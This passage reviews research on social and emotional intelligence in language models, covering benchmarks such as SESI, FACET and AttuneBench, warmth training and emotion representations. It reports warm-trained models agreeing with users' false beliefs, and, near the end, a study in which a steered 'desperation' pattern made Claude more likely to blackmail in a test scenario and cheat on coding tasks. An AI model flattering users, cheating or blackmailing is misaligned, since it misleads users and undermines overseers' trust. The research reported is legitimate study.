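Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, all now long out of date. The table compares some of their SESI scores with their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Random guessing would give a SESI score of 25 percent.

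| Model | SESI (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4 | 54.4 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 49.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 41.6 | 6.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 38.0 | 59.4 |
| Vicuna, 33 billion parameters | 32.4 | 47.7 |
| davinci | 0.4 | 12.1 |

GPT-3.5 scored highest, but it beat GPT-4 by only four questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 also wrote every answer option, so writing style can't reveal the correct one, but the answer key is based on GPT-3.5's own interpretation of the forum's replies. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all nine academic tests used for comparison.

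Davinci's score of 0.4 percent means it got two answers right, while picking letters at random would have got about 125 right. OpenAI had not trained this early model to follow instructions, so presumably it rarely gave an answer that the scoring program could recognise. Xu's team reports no human scores, so nobody knows how well Reddit's own members would do from the 44-word summaries.

### Superficial friendliness

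To find out why models failed, the researchers drew 50 wrong answers at random from each model and sorted them by cause. Some avoided the question, and some were too general to be useful. But for most models, the largest group was answers the researchers called superficially friendly, which followed a fixed, kindly pattern regardless of the situation. For example, when someone had harmed the person in the story, models recommended tolerance no matter how serious the harm was.

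In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. Xu and colleagues suspected that rewarding general goals such as being helpful and harmless might teach a model to overlook the details of a particular case, but they did not test this.

Sorting the mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can make only the mistakes that the answer options allow. A model that picks the right answer to a different question will always seem to be sidestepping the one it was asked. When the right answer is firm, its reversal is lenient, so a model that picks the reversal will seem too tolerant. To show a bias toward kindness, the researchers would have needed to compare questions that had firm right answers with questions that had forgiving ones.

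Their experiments with personas give better support. They gave six models either an agreeable persona (good-natured, cooperative and trustful) or a disagreeable one (more assertive, competitive and sceptical).

| Model | No persona (%) | Agreeable (%) | Disagreeable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2 | 49.8 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 49.4 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.4 | 51.0 | 56.0 |
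| text-davinci-002 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Vicuna, 33 billion parameters | 32.4 | 26.0 | 29.0 |

The disagreeable persona scored 3 to 6 points higher than the agreeable one in all six models. Xu's team thinks that disagreeableness offset the models' excessive friendliness. But if forum voters prefer firm advice, an assertive and sceptical persona would also score higher because its answers matched that preference. Repeating the experiment with an answer key written by a different group, such as family counsellors, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

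In another experiment, models scored lower when the prompt told them to be highly socially intelligent, especially on empathy and concern. The researchers concluded that models cannot "understand" what social intelligence is. They also suggested that the instruction made the models even friendlier, which is a more modest and convincing explanation. Many people would also misread "socially intelligent" as meaning friendly.

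SESI scores also depended on details of the prompt that have little to do with social skill. Models scored higher when a story called the central character "you" rather than "a person", and when they were told they were male rather than female.

### Are social and academic intelligence separate?

The title of Xu's paper makes a claim about models that resembles Goleman's about people, that being clever is different from being good with people. The researchers compared the models' SESI scores with their scores on nine academic tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, mathematics and truthfulness. The SESI scores correlated less strongly with the academic scores than the academic scores did with one another, so the researchers concluded that social intelligence in models is distinct from academic intelligence.

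The correlations are not low, though. Calculated from the published scores of 12 of the models, SESI's correlation is about .73 with RACE, a reading test taken from school exams, .65 with GSM8K, and .53 with MMLU, a large set of exam questions. MMLU's correlation with another knowledge test, Natural Questions, is also only .53, and people don't usually treat those two tests as measuring separate intelligences. Some academic tests are much more closely correlated, such as GSM8K and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, at about .92.

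The correlation is also very uncertain with only 12 or 13 models. If the measured correlation is .65, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .9. Even that range assumes 12 unrelated models, but six of the 13 came from OpenAI and three were different sizes of Llama 2.

Among people, Mayer's emotional intelligence test correlated with verbal IQ at .36, so by that standard SESI looks more like an academic test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models differ far more than people do in size and training, and a larger model tends to be better at everything. One exception is the smallest Llama 2, which solved only 6 percent of the mathematics problems but outscored text-davinci-003, which solved 59 percent, on SESI. Meta had tuned Llama 2 for conversation, so practice at dialogue may help on SESI but not in arithmetic.

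A larger study reached a similar conclusion with human judges. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write a character's next line and thoughts in invented social scenes. In one scene, two former colleagues meet for coffee after one has raised money for his company and the other's department is facing cuts. Trained annotators compared the models' versions in pairs. Some models that score about the same on science and coding tests ranked far apart, and the researchers called social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, or almost unrelated. That is too strong, since the smaller models came last here, as they usually do on other tests. The results are consistent with two abilities that overlap but respond to different training.

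### When kindness loses

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provided a way to test SESI's idea of superficial friendliness, using stories in which a kind choice can visibly fail. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in Chinese, which the researchers also translated into English. In one, a bullied pupil confronts the problem and then turns to his teacher. The model plays the main character and chooses what to say next at each turning point, and each choice leads to a different episode. On average, a story has between nine and ten plot lines, of which one or two end with the main character reaching their goal.

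The researchers tested 19 models and 20 graduate students. The table compares the students with DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, on the Chinese version.

| Type of story | Goals reached by people (%) | Goals reached by DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating, negotiating or helping | 64.9 | 54.3 |
| Competing | 55.0 | 32.2 |
| Manipulating others or open conflict | 51.3 | 28.0 |
| All stories | 61.8 | 47.1 |

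Chen and colleagues then labelled every possible line as positive, neutral or negative in tone. In stories with only one successful ending, they looked at where a model that failed and a person who succeeded had chosen differently. Models tended to pick the positive line even when it led to failure, while people changed their manner to suit the goal. A generous concession, for instance, may please the other side in a negotiation but lose the deal. Models that chose more like people tended to reach more goals.

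Choosing only stories the model had failed on makes this kind of fault easier to find, but the researchers saw a similar pattern across all the stories. The result is also better evidence than SESI's, because whether a character reaches his goal doesn't depend on what forum voters like.

The low scores in the last group of stories are harder to interpret. A model that tends to avoid manipulating people, even in fiction, will score badly, though Goleman would count this in its favour. The stories about competition are a fairer test because there is nothing wrong with wanting to win a contest. The model scored 23 points below people on those stories. The human figures are rough because each student played only 14 stories per language.

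Models did much better when they only had to recognise a social skill. Chen's team also gave them 2,493 multiple-choice questions, such as which of several lines would best show a particular ability. The best model scored 77.6 percent in Chinese, compared with 80.2 percent for the average student. This gap of less than 3 points compares with nearly 15 at reaching goals. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study also noticed that models had trouble putting social skills into practice. Six of the ten most common topics in their written comments were about what the character did, and they complained most about models that failed to calm a conflict or see a matter through.

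### Newer models on newer tests

Later researchers have mostly built new tests rather than rerun SESI, so its scores can't be updated directly. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 137 questions set in everyday Chinese life and draws on eight theories of social intelligence, including Goleman's. A model ranks three responses to a situation from best to worst and gets credit only if the whole order is right, so random guessing would be right one time in six. Five leading models from spring 2026 averaged 75.1 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for 14 educated adults.

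The models' weakest area was communication, where they averaged 42.8 percent and people averaged 51.8. The gaps were in keeping up a conversation over several turns, reading and using nonverbal signals, and synchrony. The last two are wordless skills that SESI does not test. Communication has only 12 questions for six skills, or about two per skill, and individual models' results varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus answered every nonverbal question correctly, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered none correctly.

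One of those questions shows superficial friendliness in much newer models. Two people are meeting for the first time, and one possible greeting is a 180-degree bow. All the models and people chose the same best greeting, but 71 percent of the people ranked the bow last, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time. GPT-5.5's explanation was that the bow expressed politeness. This difference would not have appeared if the people and models had only picked the best answer.

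*ZenGen* (2026) introduces another test, SoMBench, with 3,481 questions about people's mental states, relationships and social norms. The best of 20 models scored 72.08 percent. The developers rewrote questions to make them harder and kept the ones that gave models trouble, so the score is a poor measure of how models handle ordinary social situations. SESI, NICE and SoMBench measure different things, so their scores don't form a trend.

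### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Xu's team had only guessed that training makes models too friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested a closely related idea in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, an experiment published in *Nature*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users when they are wrong.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself. Finally, they tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions included a remark about the user's feelings or a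 mistaken belief.

| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects him, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

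Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, and they consistently made fewer errors than the warm models. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less reliable. The researchers note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining distress with a factual mistake may be rare.

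Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disputed the explanation. They trained three small models on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same source and included a version trained on the original replies. That version did at least as much damage as the warm one. For example, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 14 points after training on the original replies but rose by 2 points after training on the warm ones. They attributed the damage to the mismatch between casual conversations and the factual questions in the tests.

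Both findings can be true. Any further training on chat seems to reduce small models' general ability, and the smallest model in the *Nature* study was the only one to do worse on a test of general knowledge. The cold training control used much larger models, in which further training did little harm unless the replies were warm. Shi's own results don't rule out harm from warmth. When the team trained models on examples that matched the tests, uniformly warm replies hardly affected mathematics, but all three models' scores fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model sticks to its own beliefs under pressure.

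A model can also fail a distressed user by offering comfort instead of an answer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the accuracy of an untrained copy of Llama fell from 43 to 29 percent. Sometimes it referred the user to a crisis service without answering the medical question.

Shi's team also tried matching the tone to the situation: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was wrong, and warm for emotional support. This is closer to Goleman's idea of empathy than constant warmth is, but it barely reduced flattery. On a test of whether models go along with the user's opinion, Llama did not go along in 9.6 percent of its answers, up from 3.7 percent.

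## Emotional intelligence scores of language models

Xu's team wrote SESI for machines, but other researchers have given language models tests designed for people, to compare the models with humans. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* describes two ways in which a machine might acquire emotional skill. Engineers can build a narrow system around a psychological theory and count how often it names the right emotion, as Picard's group did, or the skill can emerge in a large general-purpose model not built for the task. A general model has no agreed measure of emotional skill, so human tests are an obvious substitute.

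These tests follow Salovey and Mayer's ability model or something close to it. Unlike Goleman's inventories, they don't collect colleagues' observations of a person's behavior over months of work, so a high score is not evidence that a language model has Goleman's competencies.

### An EQ of 117

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first such tests, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). For each of 40 short stories, the test-taker divides ten points among four emotions to show how strongly the character feels each. In one story, a girl's model aeroplane falls a minute after take-off, and she then finds a part she could improve. Wang's team gave the test to 541 students and used their average answers as the key, a form of consensus scoring. For the aeroplane story, the students gave 3.56 points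 to "expectant", 3.09 to "excited", 1.78 to "joyful" and 1.57 to "frustrated".

A test-taker's score is the distance from that key. The researchers square the four differences, add them and take the square root. Someone who answered 3, 3, 2 and 2 would be 0.75 away, and someone who gave all ten points to "frustrated" would be 9.8 away. The students' average distance over the whole test was 2.79. GPT-4's was 1.89, which the researchers converted to an EQ of 117, higher than 89 percent of the students. GPT-3.5 scored 103, an early version of Claude scored 106, and the weakest model that finished the test scored 83. Three models could not finish it. For the rest, the researchers reported each model's best result after trying different prompts, an advantage the students did not have.

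Moderate answers tend to score well because keys made from hundreds of people's answers tend to lie near the middle. Someone who gave 2.5 points to every emotion without reading the story would be 1.7 from the key on the aeroplane question and 1.1 from it on the other question that the paper prints in full, about a woman with a malignant tumour. The average, 1.4, is as good as the best student's average. The other 38 stories may have more lopsided keys, and scoring an even split on all 40 would show whether it does as well on the whole test.

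Wang and colleagues also checked whether the same stories were difficult for the models and the students. GPT-4's pattern of errors correlated with the students' average pattern at .28. Vicuna's correlated at −.02, although its EQ was above average. They concluded that models with very low correlations probably use a different mechanism from people. But individual students correlated with their own group's pattern at only .20 on average, and about one student in six would also count as using a different mechanism by the researchers' cut-off.

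### Six models take five tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, used five established tests with better answer keys. In the winter of 2024–25, they gave the tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the results with the scores of the people in the tests' original validation studies.

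| Test | Task | People (%) | Models (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 52 | 78 | 26 |
| STEU | Work out what someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 67 | 85 | 18 |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts you would have after a setback at work | 56 | 86 | 30 |
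| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 45 | 75 | 30 |

On average, the six models scored 81 percent and people scored 56 percent. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76 percent. Developers have since replaced all six with stronger models.

Some questions are easy. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers' post about the study, describes Alex, who suddenly feels fear while walking home. The test-taker has to say whether he forgot his office keys, heard laughter, saw a barking dog behind a fence, or heard footsteps in a dark alley. Others are harder. In one GECo question, a colleague you like tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes.

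Experts set the answer key for the STEM, and most of the other four keys come from theories of emotion or conflict. None of the five is based simply on what most people choose. For GECo Management, psychologists sorted the options into five styles of handling conflict, such as compromise and avoidance, and each style is the right answer to four of the 20 questions. A model that always accommodated the other person would therefore get 20 percent, so superficial friendliness alone would not produce a high score.

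The people in the comparison were mostly students, along with some university staff and paid online workers. When Schlegel's team later gave GECo Management to 97 British and American adults, the adults averaged 54 percent, compared with 45 percent in the original group. Using the higher average would cut the models' lead on that test from 30 points to 21. In their significance tests, the researchers also treated 60 runs by six models as 60 separate test-takers. This exaggerates the certainty of the results, but gaps of 18 to 30 points are large enough to be convincing anyway.

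### What people would do and what they know

The two widest gaps are on the two GECo tests, probably partly because of how the tests are worded. In one question, you finish an important project, your boss complains that you neglected your other work, and you choose what you would think. One option is that your boss is always unfair and you should consider quitting. An irritated person who honestly chooses it loses marks, even if they know that brooding will not help.

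Schlegel and colleagues say they instructed the models to choose the correct option. A model has no boss and no habit of brooding to report, so even with identical wording it would answer from knowledge, while people would answer about themselves. People also scored only 56 percent on GECo Regulation, where guessing would average 50 percent because test-takers pick two of four thoughts and get half a mark for each good one.

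The researchers treat the difference as an advantage for machines. People often perform below their best because they are tired or in a bad mood, and they sometimes avoid reading a partner's feelings accurately because the truth would hurt. The researchers argue that a model can perform at its best in every interaction. They limit their claim to cognitive empathy, the understanding of what somebody feels, and leave open whether a machine could feel it too. They think understanding may be enough for a chatbot that gives advice or listens.

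Their argument holds only if a model that picks the right option on a test also does the right thing in conversation. Chen's branching stories give reason to doubt this, since models nearly matched students at recognising a social skill but fell far behind at using one to reach a goal. Schlegel's team concede that real conversations are more ambiguous than test questions, that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's answers, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so the answer keys may be wrong for other cultures.

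### Answers learned in training

The models might also have trained on the test questions, since those of the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online in full. Schlegel and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but their data offer some evidence against it. The models did best on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright and could not be printed by the researchers. They still missed about one question in five on the two oldest public tests. They also tended to miss the questions that people missed. Across the questions, the share of people who answered correctly correlated with the share of models that did at .46. If the models had memorised the answers, there would be no particular reason for them to find the same questions difficult as people did.

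GECo Regulation gives half marks, which makes it easier to score well on, so the comparison between tests is not conclusive. A direct check would be to rewrite the public questions with new names, settings and answer orders and see whether scores fall.

The training data of language models almost certainly included the theories behind the tests' answer keys. A student who had studied Roseman's theory, the source of the STEU's key, would have a similar advantage. The theories provide real knowledge about emotions, but only as psychologists understand them, and the models' scores can't show whether that knowledge would help with a person who doesn't react as the theory predicts.

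### The tests that GPT-4 wrote

In the second part of the study, GPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. The researchers first gave it the right answers to the questions it had missed, then refined their prompts until the new questions had the same form as the old ones. To check whether GPT-4 had just reworded the originals, they had 434 people rate the similarity of more than 3,000 pairs of old and new stories. The raters found no very similar original for 88 percent of the new stories.

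Another 467 people took an original test and GPT-4's version of it. Alpha, in the table, measures how consistently a test's questions go together.

| Test | Correct, original (%) | Correct, GPT-4's version (%) | Alpha, original | Alpha, GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (short form) | 69 | 93 | .48 | .58 |
| STEU (short form) | 63 | 62 | .41 | .11 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68 | 47 | .57 | .43 |
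| GECo Regulation | 54 | 65 | .76 | .94 |
| GECo Management | 54 | 49 | .49 | .43 |

Across all five tests, people got 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the two sets were equally difficult. Yet four of the five pairs differed significantly. GPT-4's STEM was much easier than the original and its GEMOK-Blends much harder, and these differences cancelled out in the average. Its version of the STEU has an alpha of .11, which for 19 questions implies an average correlation of less than .01, so the questions measure almost nothing in common.

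The AlphaGalileo press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* quotes Schlegel as saying that the new tests proved as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals. The paper more cautiously reports statistical equivalence only for difficulty, with small differences on the other measures. It recommends using GPT-4 for first drafts, which psychologists would then have to try out on people.

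For several of the GEMOK-Blends questions that GPT-4 wrote, only a few people chose the answer marked correct. Either most people missed something in those stories, or GPT-4's answer key was wrong. Scores can't settle which, because they depend on the key.

### FACET: nine models and ten skills

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether EI is one ability in people. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, asked the same about machines. Their test, FACET, has 480 items, each in Chinese and English, and draws on the same four-part theory as the MSCEIT. It divides EI into three components and ten skills:

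- **Perception:** recognising stated emotions and hidden ones.
- **Cognition:** predicting how someone will feel, choosing a socially suitable response, and grading the risk of suicide on a scale of five levels.
- **Interaction:** matching the user's mood, showing understanding, drawing out deeper feelings, helping the user to manage them, and sounding natural.

Language models drafted the items, and psychologists and psychotherapists edited them. The 300 perception and cognition items have fixed answers. For interaction, each model replies to a user's message, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the replies in pairs. Lv and colleagues converted its judgements into chess-style Elo ratings, which are higher for models that win more often or against better opponents.

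| Model | Fixed answers, Chinese (%) | Interaction, Chinese (Elo) | Fixed answers, English (%) | Interaction, English (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 1088 | 57.4 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 825 | 53.8 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6 | 994 | 53.4 | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5 | 975 | 47.1 | 1089 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 1054 | 44.0 | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2 | 1252 | 49.7 | 1080 |
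| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 1214 | 46.9 | 1263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1 | 996 | 39.8 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7 | 997 | 43.7 | 1150 |

GPT-5 came second on questions with fixed answers in both languages, but in conversation it came last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 showed the reverse pattern. Calculated from the table, the correlation between the two kinds of score is −.25 in Chinese and −.08 in English. Without GPT-5, the Chinese correlation is .07. The scores show no sign that models that read emotions better also reply better.

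Models that score well on one fixed-answer skill don't always score well on the others either. In Chinese, scores for recognising stated emotions correlated at .81 with scores for grading suicide risk, but at −.27 with scores for choosing a suitable social response.

One of FACET's examples shows how GPT-5 lost points. A woman has prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a present, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao identified that contrast as what hurt her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her communication frameworks and a list of options.

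GPT-5's weak performance on FACET seems to reflect its default style more than a lack of ability. It had the second-highest English rating for helping users to manage their feelings, where practical suggestions help, but the lowest for sounding natural. Huang and colleagues found that one added instruction made GPT-5 much better at holding back advice. FACET tests models without such an instruction and also penalises long replies, so a model that tends to write lists of options loses marks both for giving advice and for length.

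The choice of judge also affects the scores. To choose one, Lv's team compared seven models' verdicts with those of three psychologists. GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro did (kappa .67 against .64). The team chose Gemini mainly because it was better at spotting stiff, formulaic replies, but also because its agreement was more consistent across the five skills. Gemini was also one of the nine models being evaluated. The researchers hid the models' names and swapped the order of the replies, which should reduce favouritism, although a judge may still prefer a style like its own.

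All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on stated ones, and none got more than 38.3 percent of the hidden ones right in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the emotion "grievance", but the key gives "aversion" or "dissatisfaction". The models seem to have mistaken resistance for hurt, an error that would matter to a manager. The scoring is also strict, because near misses get no credit and the list of 62 emotions includes annoyance, irritability, resentment and anger.

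### AttuneBench: predicting what one person wanted

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations on assigned topics, such as money or romantic relationships, each with one of eight chatbots whose names they did not know. They then went through every conversation turn by turn, marking where their mood had changed and answering yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done and what they would have preferred. They also wrote the reply they would have liked and ranked it against two replies from the chatbot. Eleven newer models read the conversations and tried to predict these annotations.

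The models' overall scores ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, but different models did best on different skills. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 were best at predicting which of two replies a person preferred, at about 64 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Five models' rankings of the replies had a slight negative correlation with people's rankings. On the yes-or-no questions about what a person would have wanted, Mistral Large scored highest, at 83 percent, and the two Opus models scored lowest, at 77 percent. Every model was poor at naming the emotions that people had marked.

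Lubrano and colleagues calculated correlations across all 2,200 combinations of a model and a conversation. Scores on closely related skills were correlated, at .61 for two ways of scoring emotion labels and .60 for the two kinds of yes-or-no question. Scores for predicting which reply a person preferred correlated at −.04 with scores for reading emotions and at −.10 with scores on the yes-or-no questions about preferences. The researchers concluded that emotionally intelligent behaviour consists of separable abilities.

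Part of that independence may be random error. One of the three people who later tried to predict the participants' answers had been a participant himself. Weeks after his own conversation, he chose between its replies again and matched his original choices only 60 percent of the time. That is a single conversation, but the three predictors also barely agreed with one another about which reply a person would prefer. If people's preferences shift that much, 64 percent may be close to the best any predictor can do, and measures with that much random error can't correlate strongly with other measures.

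Three of the eleven people supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so the sample is also narrower than its size suggests. All eleven models were worse at reading the emotions of the five people with a mental health diagnosis than those of the six without one. With so few people, this gap could come from how a few of them describe their moods, but a company that offers emotional support should check for it in a larger group.

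AttuneBench has a great advantage over tests with a fixed answer key because it relies on the judgment of the person who was in the conversation. The same reply may comfort one user and irritate another. The benchmark's results also bear on Schlegel's argument that a model performs at its best in every interaction. As conversations went on, the models' accuracy in judging what the chatbot had done fell from 86.6 to 83.2 percent. The drop is small, but most of these conversations had only five or six turns.

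### A pattern across models is not a pattern across people

In people, the parts of EI are loosely related, as they were on the MSCEIT 2. In Schlegel's study, people's scores on the original tests correlated with their scores on another EI test at an average of .32. Together with FACET's −.25, these results suggest that EI is more fragmented in machines than in people, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this comparison.

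Mayer's team tested 3,000 people. With nine models, a measured correlation of −.25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.8 to .5. Across AttuneBench's eleven models, average scores for predicting preferred replies and for answering the yes-or-no questions about preferences have a correlation of −.36, and the range of compatible true values is nearly as wide. As with SESI, some of the models are also related, since four of the eleven came from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

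The choice of models matters as much as their number. Lv and Lubrano mostly tested leading models, which are all fairly capable, and this causes the same range restriction that made IQ look unimportant among scientists. Xu's team included models that could hardly do arithmetic, and found a strong correlation between social and academic scores. So although psychologists can't change the human population, a researcher testing models can make machine EI look unified or fragmented by adding or removing a few weak ones.

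Differences between language models come largely from decisions in a few companies, whereas differences between people come from genes, upbringing and experience. If one developer rewards short, warm replies and another rewards thorough advice, their models will differ in how they interact but not in their knowledge of emotions. The correlation between knowledge of emotions and style of interaction will change when the companies change what they reward. An instruction can also change a model's manner within seconds, so a score applies only to the model with the prompt used in the test.

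Even among people, a correlation between abilities across individuals doesn't show how those abilities interact within one person. Good typists are faster and more accurate than poor ones, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. For machines, experiments that alter a single model are better evidence. For example, when Ibrahim's team trained models to be warmer, the models made more factual errors, so warmth and accuracy were not independent, at least in those models.

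Among current models, a good score for reading emotions is a poor predictor of the quality of the reply, so a company choosing a chatbot should test the two separately. These results bear on Goleman's view that reading emotions well helps people handle relationships.

### Functional emotional intelligence

All these scores depend on the assumption that a system can have EI in some sense even if it feels nothing. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) tries to define that sense. Inflection AI, which funded the work, developed the chatbot Pi and so has an interest in how people measure emotionally skilled chatbots.

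They propose "functional EI", meaning capacities that play the same role in an interaction as human EI does. They ask four things of a machine:

- **Sensing** emotional cues, such as distress, pride or mixed feelings in a message.
- **Explaining** an emotion in its context, by giving reasons that make it understandable.
- **Responding** in a way that is empathetic, specific and safe.
- **Adapting** over time, for instance by repairing a misstep or adjusting to a user's preferences or culture.

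Functional EI comes in degrees and doesn't require words. Parks and colleagues mention chimpanzees that console the losers of fights and service dogs that respond to their handlers' distress.

They set aside the question of felt experience because they see no reason to think that AI systems are conscious and no clear way to find out. Without a clear way to find out, though, the lack of evidence tells us little. Leaving the question open still makes sense for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot helps its users.

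All four abilities concern the user, so Parks's team, like XiaoIce's designers, leave out the half of Goleman's grid that concerns oneself. Picard kept the skills of regulating and using one's own emotions on her list, provided the machine has emotions.

They restore Goleman's requirement, which the engineers had omitted, that influence should not become manipulation. In their view, a person who reads others' feelings to exploit them is less emotionally intelligent than one who uses the same skill for mutual benefit. They apply this to chatbots that encourage sad users to rely on them, or that sell data about users' moods to advertisers. An unsafe reply should mean automatic failure. Salovey and Mayer would classify this as a judgement about how someone uses a skill. Reporting the skill and its use separately can be clearer, because a manipulative companion app may be very good at reading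 people, and a low EI score would hide that.

Parks and colleagues also say a good test should involve experts, cover several turns of conversation, include voice and faces as well as text, work across cultures, and report how closely its human raters agreed. They think a text-only test measures only "linguistic affective competence". By these standards, FACET makes good use of experts and covers two languages but mostly uses single messages, while AttuneBench has real conversations but only in American English. Both are text-only.

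### Emotion representations inside models

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, suggests that machines may have a counterpart to the skills Parks's team dropped.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) found that the information models use to infer a person's emotion is concentrated in particular parts of the network. When the researchers changed a model's internal representation of how a person judges an event, such as whether somebody else is responsible for it, the emotion the model inferred shifted roughly as psychological theory predicts. This is some evidence that models do more than match emotional words.

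In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The same patterns appeared in other situations where the emotion would fit, and they affected the model's behaviour. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Strengthening the calm pattern made both less likely. Strengthening the patterns for positive emotions such as happiness and love made the model more inclined to flatter.

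The researchers call these "functional emotions" and stress that they are not evidence that the model feels anything. A model trained on human writing needs some representation of desperation to predict what a desperate character will do, and it may use the same representation when it writes as an assistant. The patterns also seem to depend on the current passage, whereas a human mood can last all day.

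Still, they make self-management a practical question. A pattern of desperation can lead a model to cheat while its written reasoning stays composed, so a test that scores only the wording of replies would miss the pattern. Regulating such a state would mean preventing it from driving the model's choices. Breazeal designed the warning signals in her robot, whereas this mechanism arose in training.

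Goleman wrote in 1998 that computers could not yet match the flight attendant he described. A language model can now write a teasing line like hers on request, but she also judged that teasing would work better than reciting the rules. FACET's low scores for hidden emotions suggest that this kind of judgement is harder for models than writing the line.

In *The Focused Leader* (2013), a *Harvard Business Review* article, Goleman distinguishes three kinds of empathy: understanding another person's perspective, feeling what they feel, and sensing what they need from you, which he calls empathic concern. Schlegel's tests are evidence of understanding, but no test of answers can establish feeling. Concern can be partly observed in what someone does when helping requires a sacrifice. A developer could test whether a companion chatbot lets a tired user say good night even though its maker counts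 long sessions as success.
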